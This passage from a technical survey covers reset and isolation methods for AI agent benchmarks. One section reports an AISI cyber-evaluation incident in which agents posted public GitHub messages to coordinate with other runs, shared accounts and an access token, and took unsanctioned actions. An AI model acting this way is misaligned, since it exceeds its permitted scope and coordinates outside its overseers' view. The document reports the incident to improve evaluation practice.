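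Only three benchmarks provide explicit evidence that their runs are separate. The others usually describe a reset but do not show that it covers everything relevant. OSWorld, for example, restores the virtual machine before each task, but its sources do not document what happens to services outside the machine. WorkArena's sources describe a cleanup after a task but no check that it succeeded.

These findings cover what the benchmarks document, not how they behave. A benchmark with a "not reported" entry may handle unfinished work well in undocumented code. A well-documented benchmark can also have faults. τ-bench has no gaps in the table, but Chen found that its reward function leaves the reference solution in the database after scoring.

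One person did all the coding, using sources available on 15 August 2026, and nobody independently repeated it. The researchers chose the ten benchmarks to cover different ways in which effects can outlast a run, so the counts can't be generalized to all agent benchmarks. They did not count how many benchmarks achieve finality, because that requires knowing the period over which each outcome applies, which the sources did not consistently state.

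### Keeping a record of open effects

An ordinary log shows that the agent requested Ana's credit and that the shop accepted the request. It may not show whether the credit ever arrived. Casheekar and Tangirala therefore propose an open-effects record, with an entry for every operation or resource that might still matter after the endpoint. An entry for the queued credit might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the credit |
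|---|---|
| Run and task | Trial 12, return and credit |
| Initiating event | Tool call 6 at 10:02, credit 40 to Ana |
| Resource and controller | A job in the shop's payment queue |
| Observation handle | Job number 831 |
| Effect status | Pending at the endpoint, succeeded at 10:09 |
| Possible transition | While pending, the job could still succeed or fail within the 24 hours that count |
| Cross-run scope | Ana's account, if another trial uses this shop |
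| Verification | Queue and balance read at 10:10 |
| Analysis disposition | Effect closed |

The handle lets the evaluator ask the shop directly about the job instead of relying on the agent's description. The evaluator updates the entry at the endpoint and after every attempt to observe, cancel or remove the effect.

The status and the disposition are separate fields because a decision about the analysis does not change what happens in the shop. An evaluator may decide to report a pending credit as unresolved, but the credit stays in the queue and can still reach the next trial. The entry above closes the effect because the job has finished. But Ana's balance is still 40, so the evaluator must also restore it or use a new copy of the shop before counting the next trial as separate.

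Software around the tools can create most entries automatically, and the agent can report others, but both can miss some. If the host's software doesn't detect a background process, the process won't appear in the record, so an empty record doesn't prove that nothing is pending. Casheekar and Tangirala recommend checking the entries against the system itself where possible. They illustrate the record with their own replay but do not measure how completely it would capture the open effects in a working benchmark.

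### Accounts left for other runs

An incident in July 2026 showed how runs can become connected outside their machines. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. Virtual machines isolated the agents from AISI's other systems, but AISI deliberately gave them internet access.

According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and agents in other runs found and used them. Herald Business' *AI agents met on the real internet* (2026) adds that one agent had posted an access token, which works much like a password, on a public page. Other agents began using the same account, which was limited to 5,000 requests an hour. One of them posted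 advice on saving requests and told the others to wait 10 minutes between changes.

The runs could therefore affect each other in at least two ways. An agent could start with an account already created, and every request it made left fewer for the other runs.

One model's run may also have affected another's. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, a company blog post about the incident, states that a run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol picked up a token from a run of Anthropic's Mythos 5. If so, GPT-5.6 Sol's actions in that run depended partly on Mythos 5's earlier work, and the result does not cleanly measure either model.

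Replacing the virtual machine after each run would not have broken the connection between runs, because the accounts were on GitHub. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there. AISI also says the collaborating agents were being assessed at the same time, and a reset between runs cannot separate runs that overlap.

AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, but says that the 19 were not separate incidents and mostly came from one sustained line of activity. Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%, but this is not a rate from 122 independent attempts, because some of the runs shared accounts and instructions. The conditions were also unusual, because AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

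AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI has since tightened internet access, started monitoring tests as they run and resumed most of its evaluations.

### When waiting is impractical

In the replay, waiting took at most about a quarter of a second, but a bank transfer can take days to settle, and a refund may need a manager's approval. Some services offer no way to check a request's outcome. Waiting can also be unsafe. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the first alert because agents that were acting against real people could have done harm if they had continued.

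An evaluator who cannot wait can report the affected trials as unresolved. Suppose 60 of 100 trials of the shop task have passed, 25 have failed, and 15 still have a credit in the queue that will decide the verdict. The success rate is then between 60% and 75%. Gao and Zhou calculate their range in the same way, but their unknown runs already had an outcome that the stored files did not show. Here the outcome does not exist yet, so only later observation can narrow the range. Leaving out the 15 trials would give 60 of 85, or 71%, which is right only if the pending trials pass as often as the rest.

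The evaluator could instead report only how often the shop had accepted a correct request by the endpoint, which it can establish without waiting. This is a different outcome, however, and it can rank the agents differently. Suppose the shop accepts a request from one agent in 80 of 100 trials but later rejects 20 of these because the order was not eligible. It accepts a request from another agent in 70 of 100 trials, and all 70 go through. The first agent leads by 80 to 70 at the endpoint, but the second leads by 70 to 60 after the rejections. A report of the endpoint figures should therefore call them accepted requests, not completed credits.

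Evaluators can sometimes design the environment to avoid the problem. If the shop's credit tool returns only after the money has arrived, an outcome defined at the endpoint is final as soon as the agent stops. But the agent then no longer faces the delays of a real shop, where part of the job may be to check later whether the credit went through.

A trial can affect the next one even if its outcome is reported as unresolved. If a pending credit could reach the next trial, the evaluator has to isolate that trial, include the connection in the statistical analysis, or count the connected trials as one unit. When an assistant is supposed to remember earlier sessions, the connection between them is part of the task, so the natural unit is the whole series.

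On the open internet, no evaluator can list every possible effect of a run. Casheekar and Tangirala suggest declaring a limited scope and examining every relevant route within it, such as background processes, queues, login details, outside accounts and public files. The scope still has to fit the conclusion. AISI could have limited its claim of separation to its own virtual machines, but the agents shared a GitHub account, so that claim would not have justified counting the runs as separate attempts.

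## What an exact reset has to restore

A reset of the shop has to restore more than the three rows the checker reads. Even after the evaluator sets order 17 back to delivered and Ana's store credit back to 0, the agent may still be logged in from the last trial, or a web page may still show Ana's old balance of 40. Either could change what the agent does in the next trial.

### Where state lives

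An environment keeps its state in at least nine kinds of place:

| Place | Example in the shop | Possible result if the reset misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Files | A return label that the agent saved | The next agent finds the label and copies details from it |
| Databases | Ana's credit of 40 | The next credit brings her balance to 80 |
| Memory | The web server's running count of return slips | The next slip gets a different number |
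| Running processes | A script that the agent left running | The script changes orders during the next trial |
| Caches | A stored copy of Ana's account page | The page shows 40 although the database has 0 |
| Credentials | A login token from the last trial | The next agent starts logged in, or its token no longer works |
| Clocks | The last day on which Ana may return order 17 | The shop refuses a return that it accepted yesterday |
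| Random-number generators | The code in a password-reset email | The same request produces a different code |
| Outside services | A payment company's record of a refund | The company rejects the next refund as a duplicate |

If an agent types commands, an exact reset also has to restore the state of its shell, the program that executes them. This state is easy to overlook and includes the current directory, the variables the agent has set and the jobs it has started in the background. DAPLab, a Columbia University research lab that builds tools for saving and restoring agents' environments, found it harder to preserve than expected. Saving the shell process is not enough, because an interactive shell also depends on the terminal session it is attached to.

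A reset cannot turn back real time, so Shen and colleagues give some of the applications in OS-Omni a fixed date. In the banking app, the date is always 1 June 2026, so a transfer scheduled for 2 June is still in the future whenever the trial takes place.

### Three strengths of "exact"

An evaluator who calls a reset exact may mean any of three things:

- Identical bytes: the stored data is the same as in the baseline, byte for byte.
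- Identical contents: the same records have the same values, even if the computer stores them differently.
- Identical behaviour: every later sequence of actions has the same results as it would have had from the baseline.

If the evaluator deletes and re-enters order 17, the database program may store it in a different part of the file, so the bytes differ even though the contents are the same. Comparing hashes of a canonical form, as described earlier for τ-bench, checks whether the contents are identical.

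Identical behaviour can be written as

out(s, a) = out(s₀, a) for every sequence of actions a

Here s is the state after the reset, and s₀ is the baseline. If an agent performs the actions a starting from s, out(s, a) is both everything the environment returns and the state it ends in.

In a deterministic environment, identical bytes in all nine places would guarantee identical behaviour. But evaluators usually compare only a disk or a database. Two shops with identical disks can behave differently if one has a different date or a script still running. Two shops that differ only in an old log file that no program reads will behave the same.

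In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) consider an agent to have returned a computer to an earlier state only if the same later actions have the same outcomes from the recovered state as from the original. They call this standard transition-consistent recovery. They argue that comparing screenshots is unreliable because an agent may have changed a hidden settings file without changing what appears on the screen.

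Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, made two copies of a simulated file system, one complete and one containing only its publicly visible contents. Both copies passed a comparison of the visible state. They then created a new file in each copy. In the complete copy, the file appeared in the original's current folder. In the other, it appeared in the top folder, because that copy lacked the private variable that stored the current folder.

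No practical test of behaviour can try every later action. Bang and colleagues first replay a successful run several times and keep it only if it succeeds every time. They then take the computer to a point partway through the run, let an agent go wrong from there, and have a model try to restore that point. They then carry out the remaining actions of the original run and check whether the task still succeeds. They also require the restored screen to match. This tests only one sequence of actions and one verdict, so it would miss a changed setting that the sequence never uses.

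### How evaluators restore an environment

#### Starting again from an image

An image is a stored copy of a disk, including the operating system, applications and data. After a trial, the evaluator deletes the container or virtual machine that the agent used and starts a new one from the image. This restores every file, including those the evaluator didn't know the agent had changed. Deleting the old container or machine also clears its memory and ends its processes. If the baseline includes open documents or logged-in applications, the evaluator has to set these up again after each start.

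Reintjes, Chand and colleagues (2026), in *LegacyWorld*, use a version of this method that avoids copying the whole disk. Their benchmark has 28 tasks in Windows applications, including software for dental practices and clinics. Each run goes as follows:

1. The evaluator starts a new virtual machine from a fixed base image and sets up the task.
2. It records the parts of the starting state that matter for the task.
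3. The agent works. The machine writes every change to a temporary layer, called an overlay, and leaves the base image untouched.
4. The evaluator records the final state and checks it.
5. It discards the overlay, and all the changes go with it.

A reset is needed after failed runs as well as successful ones. Reintjes and colleagues call an outcome invalid if the agent left unintended changes or returned a wrong value, whether or not it reported success. With instructions written by experts, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 78.6% of the tasks correctly and had an invalid outcome in 10.7%. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 42.9% and 35.7%. GPT-5.4 had no invalid outcomes but completed only 3.6% of the tasks. These figures are rough because each model attempted each task only once.

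In one of the dental tasks, an agent reported that it had added a new patient, but it had entered the insurance number as 4212505 instead of 1234567890. If the next run had used the same database, it would have started with an extra patient whose details were wrong.

#### Saving the application's own state

Wu and colleagues' MobileGym can reset without replacing a disk because it only has to load the structured text that describes the baseline. The text is short because it covers only the data that the agent can change. MobileGym can use the same text to start many identical phones at once, or to return a phone to a point in the middle of a task.

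This restores the contents, and it also restores the behaviour if the text includes everything that affects what happens next. Wu and colleagues can ensure that it does because they wrote all the apps. Apps on an ordinary phone keep their data in private storage, caches and remote services, and no single file describes all of it.

#### Saving running processes

Starting from an image loses whatever was in memory. The tool CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore In Userspace) instead saves a running process. It writes to disk the process's memory and other information, such as which files the process has open, and can later use these to recreate the process as it was.

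CRIU saves a process's memory but not the contents of its files. Suppose the evaluator uses it to save the shop's server before a trial and restore it afterwards, but doesn't restore the database file. The server's memory may then list order 17 as delivered while the database lists it as returned, a combination that never existed in the baseline. *Toward Systems Foundations for Agentic Exploration* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents a prototype, checkpoint-lite, that uses CRIU for the memory and an overlay for the files.

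Even saving both can miss state held on other computers. A restored process may try to continue a network exchange with a computer whose state has changed since the save. That computer may no longer accept the next message or the old login token.

#### Cleaning a source tree

Programming benchmarks often keep part of the environment on purpose, because large projects take a long time to download and compile. *DDBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 60 historical bugs from 13 distributed systems. Ten models attempted the bugs with and without extra debugging information, so the researchers had to restore the same faulty code many times.

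Their reset uses git, the program that tracks changes to source code:

1. It sets aside the description of the bug and the script that rebuilds the program.
2. It undoes changes to the files that git tracks.
3. It deletes new files and folders that git does not track.
4. If the agent has moved to another version of the code, it moves back to the faulty version.
5. It puts the two saved files back and resets any other repositories that the project includes.

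The evaluator also discards the container the agent worked in. It keeps the storage volume that holds the source code and a cache of the agents' own software, so the next run recompiles only what changed.

This method restores less than a new image does. The git command in step 3 does not delete files that git is set to ignore, which usually include compiled programs. Keeping those programs makes the next build fast, but an ignored file that the agent created or altered can also survive. The steps also don't delete commits (saved versions of the code) that the agent made, so an earlier agent's fix might remain in the repository, much like the git history that gave Claude an advantage in Anthropic's internal tests.

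Yan and colleagues also provide two commands for a more thorough reset. One deletes the storage volume for a single bug, and the other deletes every volume, image and software cache. An evaluator can use them when a clean start matters more than speed.

#### One benchmark, five resets

A benchmark that covers several operating systems may need a different method for each. OS-Omni has these:

| Platform | How OS-Omni resets it |
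|---|---|
| Linux | Returns a virtual machine to a clean snapshot |
| Windows | Restores the virtual machine's storage from a master copy |
| macOS | Makes a new copy of a baseline virtual machine |
| iOS | Makes a new copy of a simulated device |
| Android | Resets the apps and device settings through Android's debugging tool |

The Android method resets specific items on a device instead of replacing the device, so it can miss anything its developers did not think to include. OS-Omni also has 12 tasks in which the agent uses a desktop computer and an Android phone together, so two different resets have to succeed before a trial can start from the baseline.

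The reset software first restores the platform, then adds the data for the task, such as earlier orders or saved messages, and finally opens and arranges the applications. A mistake in either of the last two steps gives the agent the wrong starting state, even if the virtual machine is a perfect copy.

### What wider coverage costs

Xu and colleagues measured how long six tools take to save an environment and restore it. They varied the amount of data that had changed, either in memory or on disk. The times are in seconds:

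| Tool | No changed data | 2 GB changed in memory | 2 GB changed on disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRIU | 0.06 | 1.45 | Not saved |
| Docker (containers) | 0.42 | Not saved | 6.92 |
| Podman (containers) | 0.84 | Not saved | 12.91 |
| checkpoint-lite | 0.42 | 1.76 | 4.62 |
| Podman with CRIU | 1.66 | 18.15 | 26.65 |
| Virtual machine in Amazon's cloud | 353 | Not measured | Not measured |

Docker and Podman save files but lose memory, while CRIU saves memory but loses files. Combining Podman with CRIU saves both, but takes more than ten times as long as CRIU alone when 2 GB of memory has changed. Checkpoint-lite, a prototype built by the researchers who made this comparison, also saves both and is much faster than the combination.

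The cloud machine took almost six minutes even with no changed data. At that rate, resetting before each of 300 tasks run one after another would take about 29 hours. Evaluators can reduce the wait by running many machines at once, but they must pay for them. All these times include saving as well as restoring. An evaluator who always resets to the same baseline saves it only once, so each later reset should take less time than the table shows.

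Simulated environments can need far less time and memory. Wu and colleagues report that MobileGym restores a saved state in milliseconds. They measured about 3 seconds and 400 MB of memory to start a new copy, compared with about 78 seconds and 4.5 GB for AndroidWorld, which emulates a complete Android phone. MobileGym needs less because it leaves out most of what a real phone contains, which also makes it less realistic.

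Speed matters most when an agent restores its environment during a task. Some agents try one approach, return to an earlier point and try another, which may mean dozens of restores in a single trial. DAPLab released two tools for this. StateFork gives agents the same save and restore commands regardless of the underlying method, and Waypoint is a fast method that saves files, processes and the terminal session.

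DAPLab compared the methods by how quickly agents solved Terminal-Bench tasks. Twenty fresh attempts at each task took more than two hours and solved just under 30% of the tasks. An agent that searched for solutions using Waypoint reached the same share in under 10 minutes and then exceeded it. With Docker, the same search did about as well as the 20 fresh attempts. With Podman and CRIU, it did worse. DAPLab attributes this partly to slower snapshots and partly to the missing terminal session, which confused the agent. The comparison doesn't show how much each cause contributed, and DAPLab was testing its own product.

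The simplest adequate way to reset between trials depends on what the agent can change. If it can only call tools that write to one database, restoring that database may be enough. If it can run any command, a new machine is safer, because nobody can list in advance everything the agent might alter.

### The AppWorld replay study

Liu and Lu tested how closely a fresh copy of AppWorld can reproduce earlier runs. They re-executed the recorded code from 71 runs in which an agent had failed its task, without using a language model. Since the code was the same, any difference had to come from the environment or the way the code ran. If the fresh copy restored everything that mattered, each replay would give the original results.

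They replayed every run twice in each of two ways, for 284 replays in all. The first way used the settings declared for the original runs, including the seed, a number that determines the sequence a random-number generator produces. The second reset the generator to that seed before every step. For each way, they counted a match only if both replays matched.

A full match required three things: the same printed output, exactly the same changes to AppWorld's databases, and the same verdict with the same number of passed tests. Relaxing these requirements gave very different results:

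| What had to match | Declared settings | Reseeded before every step |
|---|---|---|
| Output, database changes and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| The same, ignoring how Python words its errors | 42 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

One run never finished its replay within the time allowed, so no method reached 71.

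#### Why the replays differed

Under the declared settings, 29 runs failed the strictest comparison. In 25 of these, the first difference was in the expiry time of a login token. AppWorld sets this time with a random number generator, so it depends on how far the generator has advanced. When Liu and Lu let the rest of the code run, 24 of the 25 ended with the right database changes and verdict, and the other never finished.

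The different expiry time did not affect the recorded code, which ignored it. But a live agent reads the output, and a small change in the text could lead it to act differently. The 66 matches therefore show that the recorded actions led to the same final records, not that an agent would have chosen the same actions.

Repeated logins were closely associated with the mismatches. All 41 runs with at most one login matched fully under both methods. Of the 30 runs with two or more logins, one matched under the declared settings and 27 matched with reseeding. The runs with repeated logins also tended to be longer and involve more apps, so the counts alone don't prove that the logins caused the mismatches.

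In the remaining four of the 29 runs, the output and the verdict matched but the database changes did not. Liu and Lu checked whether only the write order differed, and found that rows in the simulated phone app, including password-reset codes, had different values. The verdicts still matched because AppWorld's checker tests what the task requires and not every field. A matching verdict is especially weak evidence here because all 71 runs failed, and a run can fail in many ways.

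#### Matching rows and a different future

One run passed the strictest comparison under both methods. It had 65 steps, 20 logins and 1,365 requests to AppWorld's apps. Liu and Lu also compared the final database rows directly and found no differences, so the two replays appeared to have reached the same state.

Liu and Lu then made the same additional call in both replays, asking for a password-reset code for the same email address. Both calls succeeded and returned the same response, but they wrote different rows to the simulated Spotify and Gmail databases. The generators had reached different points in their sequences, so they produced different codes. When Liu and Lu set both generators to the same point before the call, the rows matched. They got the same results when they repeated the experiment.

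The environments behaved differently even though their databases had identical contents. Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the reset. Either code would work, so an agent's chance of completing a task should be the same from both states. But a researcher who wants to know exactly why one run failed may need the same codes and tokens to appear again.

#### Logged-out tokens

A second experiment on the same run had a more serious result. When a user logs in, AppWorld issues a token that the user's later requests include as proof of identity. Under the declared settings, the 20 logins produced 20 different tokens. With reseeding, all 20 produced the same token, as in the original log. The program had printed only the first token, so comparing the output did not reveal the difference.

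When a user logs out, AppWorld adds the token to a list of cancelled tokens. That list is in the program's memory, not in the database. Liu and Lu added code that logged out with the most recent token and then used the first token to read data and create a playlist:

| Replay | First and latest token | Requests after logging out | New playlists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared settings | Different | Accepted | 1 |
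| Reseeded before every step | The same | Refused | 0 |

To confirm the cause, they made the tokens the same in both replays, and both replays refused the requests. When they made the tokens different, both replays accepted the requests, although only one of the two planned repetitions of this test finished.

Unlike a different reset code, a refused login can affect whether a task succeeds, and restoring only the database would not always prevent one. In the shop, the evaluator might restore every row while the server still had a record outside the database that an earlier agent had logged out. If the next agent received the same token, the shop would refuse all its requests and the agent would fail.

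#### When to take the copy

Liu and Lu copied the database changes before AppWorld's checker ran, and this timing also affected the results. Using AppWorld's ordinary export function afterwards would have reduced full matches from 42 to 35 under the declared settings and from 68 to 58 with reseeding. The checker redirects some of the program's database connections, so the function can then export data from the wrong database.

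The agent's data was intact, and Liu and Lu found no evidence that the grades were wrong. By keeping the original connections, they recovered matching exports in all ten affected reseeded runs. Copying the state before the checker starts avoids the problem. It would also have preserved the agent's final database in τ-bench, where Chen found that the reward function replaces it.

#### How far the results apply

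The study used an old version of AppWorld (0.1.0) and only failed runs by a GPT-4o model from May 2024. Many of these runs came from related tasks. The counts therefore do not measure how often replays would differ in a current benchmark or with a current agent.

Liu and Lu also replayed 12 runs from another benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, and found no differences in anything they compared. They chose these runs to cover different tools, and most of the calls were simple file operations. Mismatches are therefore not inevitable, but 12 runs are too few to show that they are rare. The AppWorld results still establish that the problem exists, since a single run is enough to show that matching rows do not guarantee matching behaviour.

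### Environments that nobody can restore

An evaluator can restore a computer but can't make a person forget an email they have read. Wu and colleagues give this as one reason everyday phone apps are hard to use in tests, since an agent may send real messages or transfer real money. Live websites are also hard to use in tests because their owners control the data, change the pages and have no reason to give evaluators a way to reset them.

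An evaluator can try to undo each of the agent's actions with another action, such as cancelling an order the agent placed. This requires someone to define a reverse for every possible action. Xu and colleagues consider the approach unsuitable for general use because many actions, such as deleting a file or sending data over a network, have no reverse. Even a successful reversal may leave a trace. For example, a cancelled order still appears in the shop's order history, where the next agent could find it.

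The agent could instead repair the environment itself. Bang and colleagues found that agents rarely returned to an earlier state on their own, but a model directed specifically to do so succeeded more than ten times as often. Such repair may help an agent recover from a mistake during real work, but it is a poor way to prepare the next trial, because the starting state would depend on how well the previous agent cleaned up.

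Services could also make their data easier to restore. Xu and colleagues point to Amazon's S3 storage service, which can keep every version of a file instead of overwriting it. If other services worked this way, each trial could write to its own version and leave the original unchanged. The companies that run the services would have to support this, and it would not undo a message that someone has read.

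Most benchmarks replace the service with a copy they control. Shen and colleagues built 18 applications for OS-Omni, including a shop, a bank and a travel site, and 180 of its 300 tasks use them. Each application always starts with the same accounts, products and record numbers, and needs no outside service. MobileGym does the same with 12 everyday apps. Reintjes and colleagues keep the real Windows software but run it in isolated machines. Where possible, experts first checked the tasks on the systems organizations use, or on test versions of them.

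A copy is useful only if agents behave in it much as they would in the original. Wu and colleagues trained a small model in the MobileGym simulator and then tested it on a real phone. On 59 tasks chosen for the comparison, the improvement on the phone was 95.1% as large as in the simulator. They say this proves that such transfer is possible but is not a full study of it. The result measures improvement from training, so it doesn't show that a model that scores 60% in the simulator would score 60% on a phone.

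Some researchers accept the lack of a reset so that they can test agents on the apps people use. MobileBench-OL runs 1,080 tasks in 80 everyday apps on physical phones, with no way to save and restore their state. A later trial may therefore start with different accounts, app versions or data than an earlier one.

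## Checking that nothing is left after a reset

A reset script for the shop may finish without an error and still leave Ana's store credit at 40. It may have restored only the orders, or connected to the wrong copy of the database. The message "reset complete" means only that the script reached its last line, so the evaluator has to check the environment's state, just as they would after an agent reports success.

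Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, found such misleading messages in coding agents that run in a terminal. Claude Code's command for stopping a background task reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running. After a reset that relied on this command, the process could still change files during the next trial. Deleting a file did not always remove its contents either. After Li and colleagues deleted a note written by an agent, the text was still in the session record.

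### What a passing check shows

A residual check compares the environment after a reset with a baseline manifest, which is a list of items and the value each should have when a trial starts. Let M be the set of items on the list, and let r_i(s) be the reading of item i in state s. The check passes if

r_i(s) = r_i(s_0) for every i in M

Here s is the state after the reset and s_0 is the baseline. A passing result is sometimes called a residual-state proof, but it proves only that the two states agree on the items in M, and only if the readings are correct. Anything outside M could still differ.

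Suppose the reset has restored the orders but not the credit:

| Item | Baseline | After the reset | Check of the orders table | Check of orders and credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 17 | delivered | delivered | Match | Match |
| Order 18 | delivered | delivered | Match | Match |
| Ana's store credit | 0 | 40 | Not read | Mismatch |
| Result | | | Pass | Fail |

The check of the orders table reads everything on its list correctly, but the list is incomplete. This mistake is easy to make when one person writes both the reset and the check. If they forget that the shop keeps credit in a separate table, neither will cover it. To find such gaps, the evaluator can run a few trials, compare the whole environment before and after, and add whatever the agents changed to the list.

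The manifest also has to cover things that should not exist. If an earlier agent created order 19, orders 17 and 18 would still match their baseline values, so checking only those two would miss the new one. The manifest therefore needs entries such as "exactly two orders", "no background scripts" and "nobody logged in". It also has to allow harmless differences, such as a new line in a log file that no program reads.

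Even a long manifest leaves something out. In the AISI incident, a perfect match on every virtual machine would not have revealed the accounts that agents had left on GitHub. In AppWorld, two replays had identical database rows, but their random-number generators were at different points in their sequences.

### Two methods from software testing

Software developers had this problem long before AI agents. They often run thousands of small tests one after another in the same program, and one test can change something that a later test depends on. In *Empirically Revisiting the Test Independence Assumption*, Zhang, Jalali and colleagues (2014) studied 96 of these dependent tests from five issue-tracking systems. They found that dependence between tests could hide real faults and lead developers to report faults that did not exist. They also found dependent tests in all four programs they examined.

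One way to find state left behind after a reset is to run the tests in different orders and compare the results. If a test passes in one order and fails in another, something that ran before it must have affected it. This method needs no list of items to inspect, so it can reveal leftover state that nobody thought to check for. However, it finds leftover state only when that state changes the result of a later test, and trying every order quickly becomes impossible, since even ten tests have 3,628,800 possible orders.

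In *Reliable Testing* (2015), Gyori, Shi and colleagues present PolDet, a tool that compares shared memory and files before and after each test. It reports any test that changes them, even if no other test fails as a result. Among 6,105 tests in 26 projects, it reported 324. The researchers judged that 194 of these could easily affect other tests, so the other 40% were less relevant. An evaluator who compares everything in an agent's environment will probably also get some false alarms.

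Comparing results is harder with agents, because a failure after a reset may come from leftover state or from a different choice by the agent. A script with fixed actions removes this uncertainty. The evaluator can run the reference solution in a new copy of the shop, then again in a copy that was reset after an agent used it. If the final states differ in more than harmless details, the reset may have missed something.

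### A full reset procedure

A reset with a residual check has seven steps:

1. Let pending work finish, or cancel it and confirm that it can no longer take effect.
2. Save the evidence from the finished trial.
3. Restore the baseline.
4. Read the state through a channel that is separate from the reset script.
5. Compare the readings with the manifest.
6. Run the checker before the agent takes any action.
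7. Start the next trial if everything is correct. Otherwise, stop.

The evaluator deals with pending work first because a late credit could undo the restoration. It then saves the evidence, because the restoration overwrites the final state and reviewers may need that state if they later question the verdict. If the score depends on the state at the endpoint, the evaluator also needs a copy taken at that moment, before pending work changes it.

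In the shop, suppose the script then restores the two orders but not the credit. Its log correctly lists two successful updates but doesn't show that the credit was missed. A separate database query reads all three rows and returns 40 for the credit. The evaluator should also open Ana's account page, in case it still shows an old balance. The comparison in step 5 finds 40 where the manifest has 0, so the next trial does not start.

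Step 6 can catch a mistake in the manifest itself. Suppose someone created the manifest from a shop in which a trial had already run, so it lists the credit as 40. The comparison then passes because the manifest and the shop contain the same wrong value. Testing each of the task's conditions separately, as recommended earlier, exposes the mistake because the credit condition already holds. A faulty checker can change the environment, as in τ-bench, so it is safer to run this step on a copy or repeat the comparison afterwards.

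Nothing should be able to change the shop between the last check and the start of the trial. Otherwise, the trial may start from a state that the evaluator hasn't checked. The evaluator can prevent this with a lock, which makes other programs wait to make changes.

When a check fails, the evaluator should repeat the whole reset or replace the environment. Correcting Ana's balance by hand is not enough, because a reset that missed one item may have missed others. The failed reset does not count against the agent, since the trial has not begun. The evaluator should still run the planned trial later, because skipping it could leave too few trials of tasks that often follow a difficult reset.

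### Positive controls

If a residual check never finds anything, the resets may all be working, or the check may be unable to detect residue. To distinguish the two, the evaluator can run a positive control, which means planting known residue and confirming that the check finds it. In the shop, the evaluator could set Ana's credit to 40 after a successful reset and then run the check, which should fail. If the check reads only the orders table, it will pass, and the evaluator will learn that it misses changes to credit. The evaluator then restores the baseline and confirms that the check passes again.

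The evaluator can test the check alone by planting the residue, a credit of 40, after the reset. If the evaluator plants it before the reset instead, a pass could mean either that the reset removed it or that the check missed it. Once the check has found the credit, the evaluator can plant it before another reset to see whether the reset removes it. These tests cover the starting state, whereas the known-answer controls described earlier test the checker's verdict on finished work.

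Controls are useful because finding no leftover data is good evidence only if the inspection would have found any that was there. Li and colleagues inspected files and processes after an agent's task had ended and found nothing left behind. They caution that this does not prove that the agents protect such data, because they did not examine physical memory and their process monitoring had missed one of 15 short-lived helper processes.

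In *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a numerical standard for monitoring software. Testers deliberately introduce K violations, and the monitor detects D of them, giving a sensitivity of D/K. The study is inconclusive unless the lower end of the confidence interval for this sensitivity exceeds a limit the testers set in advance.

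The same calculation works for planted residue. If a check finds all K items and the attempts are independent, the lower 95% bound on its sensitivity is 0.05^(1/K):

| Planted items, all found | Lower bound on sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

This assumes that each attempt gives new information. Repeating the same control is useful when detection depends on timing, as with a process that runs only briefly. But a database query that leaves out the credit table will miss the credit every time, so 20 identical attempts are no more informative than one. For that kind of check, the evaluator should plant residue in different places, such as a database row, a file, a stored web page and a login session.

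### PLCBench: resets on physical controllers

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) applied a procedure of this kind to real industrial hardware in *PLCBench*. A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small computer that reads sensors and operates equipment such as pumps and heaters. The researchers tested whether an agent with network access to a PLC could drive a process into a hazardous condition and keep it there. They used four commercial controllers but simulated the tanks and heaters, so nothing could be damaged.

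An evaluator can delete a virtual machine after each trial, but a physical controller has to be reused, and it keeps its values between runs. In the simplest of the four processes, a water tank starts at 50%, and the agent succeeds if the level stays above 85% for 30 seconds. If a reset returned the tank to 50% but left the controller in manual mode with the inlet open and the drain closed, as an earlier agent had set it, the tank could fill and the next agent could succeed without doing anything.

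In the researchers' equations, the inlet adds 5 percentage points per second and a small leak removes 0.5. The level would pass 85% in about eight seconds. At 90%, a safety rule closes the inlet and opens the drain, but the manual settings apply again as soon as the level drops below 90%. The level would therefore stay close to 90%. The next trial would succeed in under 40 seconds even if the agent did nothing, because the evaluator checks only the tank level.

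#### Before any agent runs

For each of the 16 combinations of a controller and a process, Zhou and colleagues first confirm that the controller and the simulation respond to each other and that a program in the agent's isolated environment can read from and write to the controller. They then reset everything, read the values back and let the system run for an hour without an agent. Neither the success condition nor a milder warning condition may occur during that hour.

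An hour is also the time limit for a trial. A short run could miss residue that takes time to have an effect. The researchers' own scripts took between 50.5 and 345.1 seconds to reach the hazardous conditions, so a 10-second run could not rule out even residue that pushes the system directly towards one of them.

After the hour without an agent, the researchers reset the system again and run one of these scripts, which the agents never see, to confirm that success is possible. They then reset the system a final time to clear the script's changes, and read back its state. They repeat the whole process if a change to the controller's program, the simulation, the reset or the evaluator could affect the results.

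#### Before and after each trial

The hour-long test shows that the baseline is stable, but it cannot show that every later reset works. Each trial therefore has its own checks:

1. The software takes a reset lock for the controller. Only one operation at a time can change that controller's state, although trials on other controllers can continue.
2. It restores the simulated process and the controller's values.
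3. It reads the values back from the controller through the controller's own protocol and confirms that the controller is in the expected operating mode. If either check fails, the trial does not start.
4. It starts recording, and the agent works for up to 100 actions or one hour.
5. It finalizes the evidence before changing anything, and the evaluator scores the trial from that evidence.
6. It restores and checks the controller and the process a second time.

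The second restoration is useful even though the next trial also begins with one, because it can reveal a problem immediately after the trial that caused it. The check before the next trial can then catch anything that has changed since.

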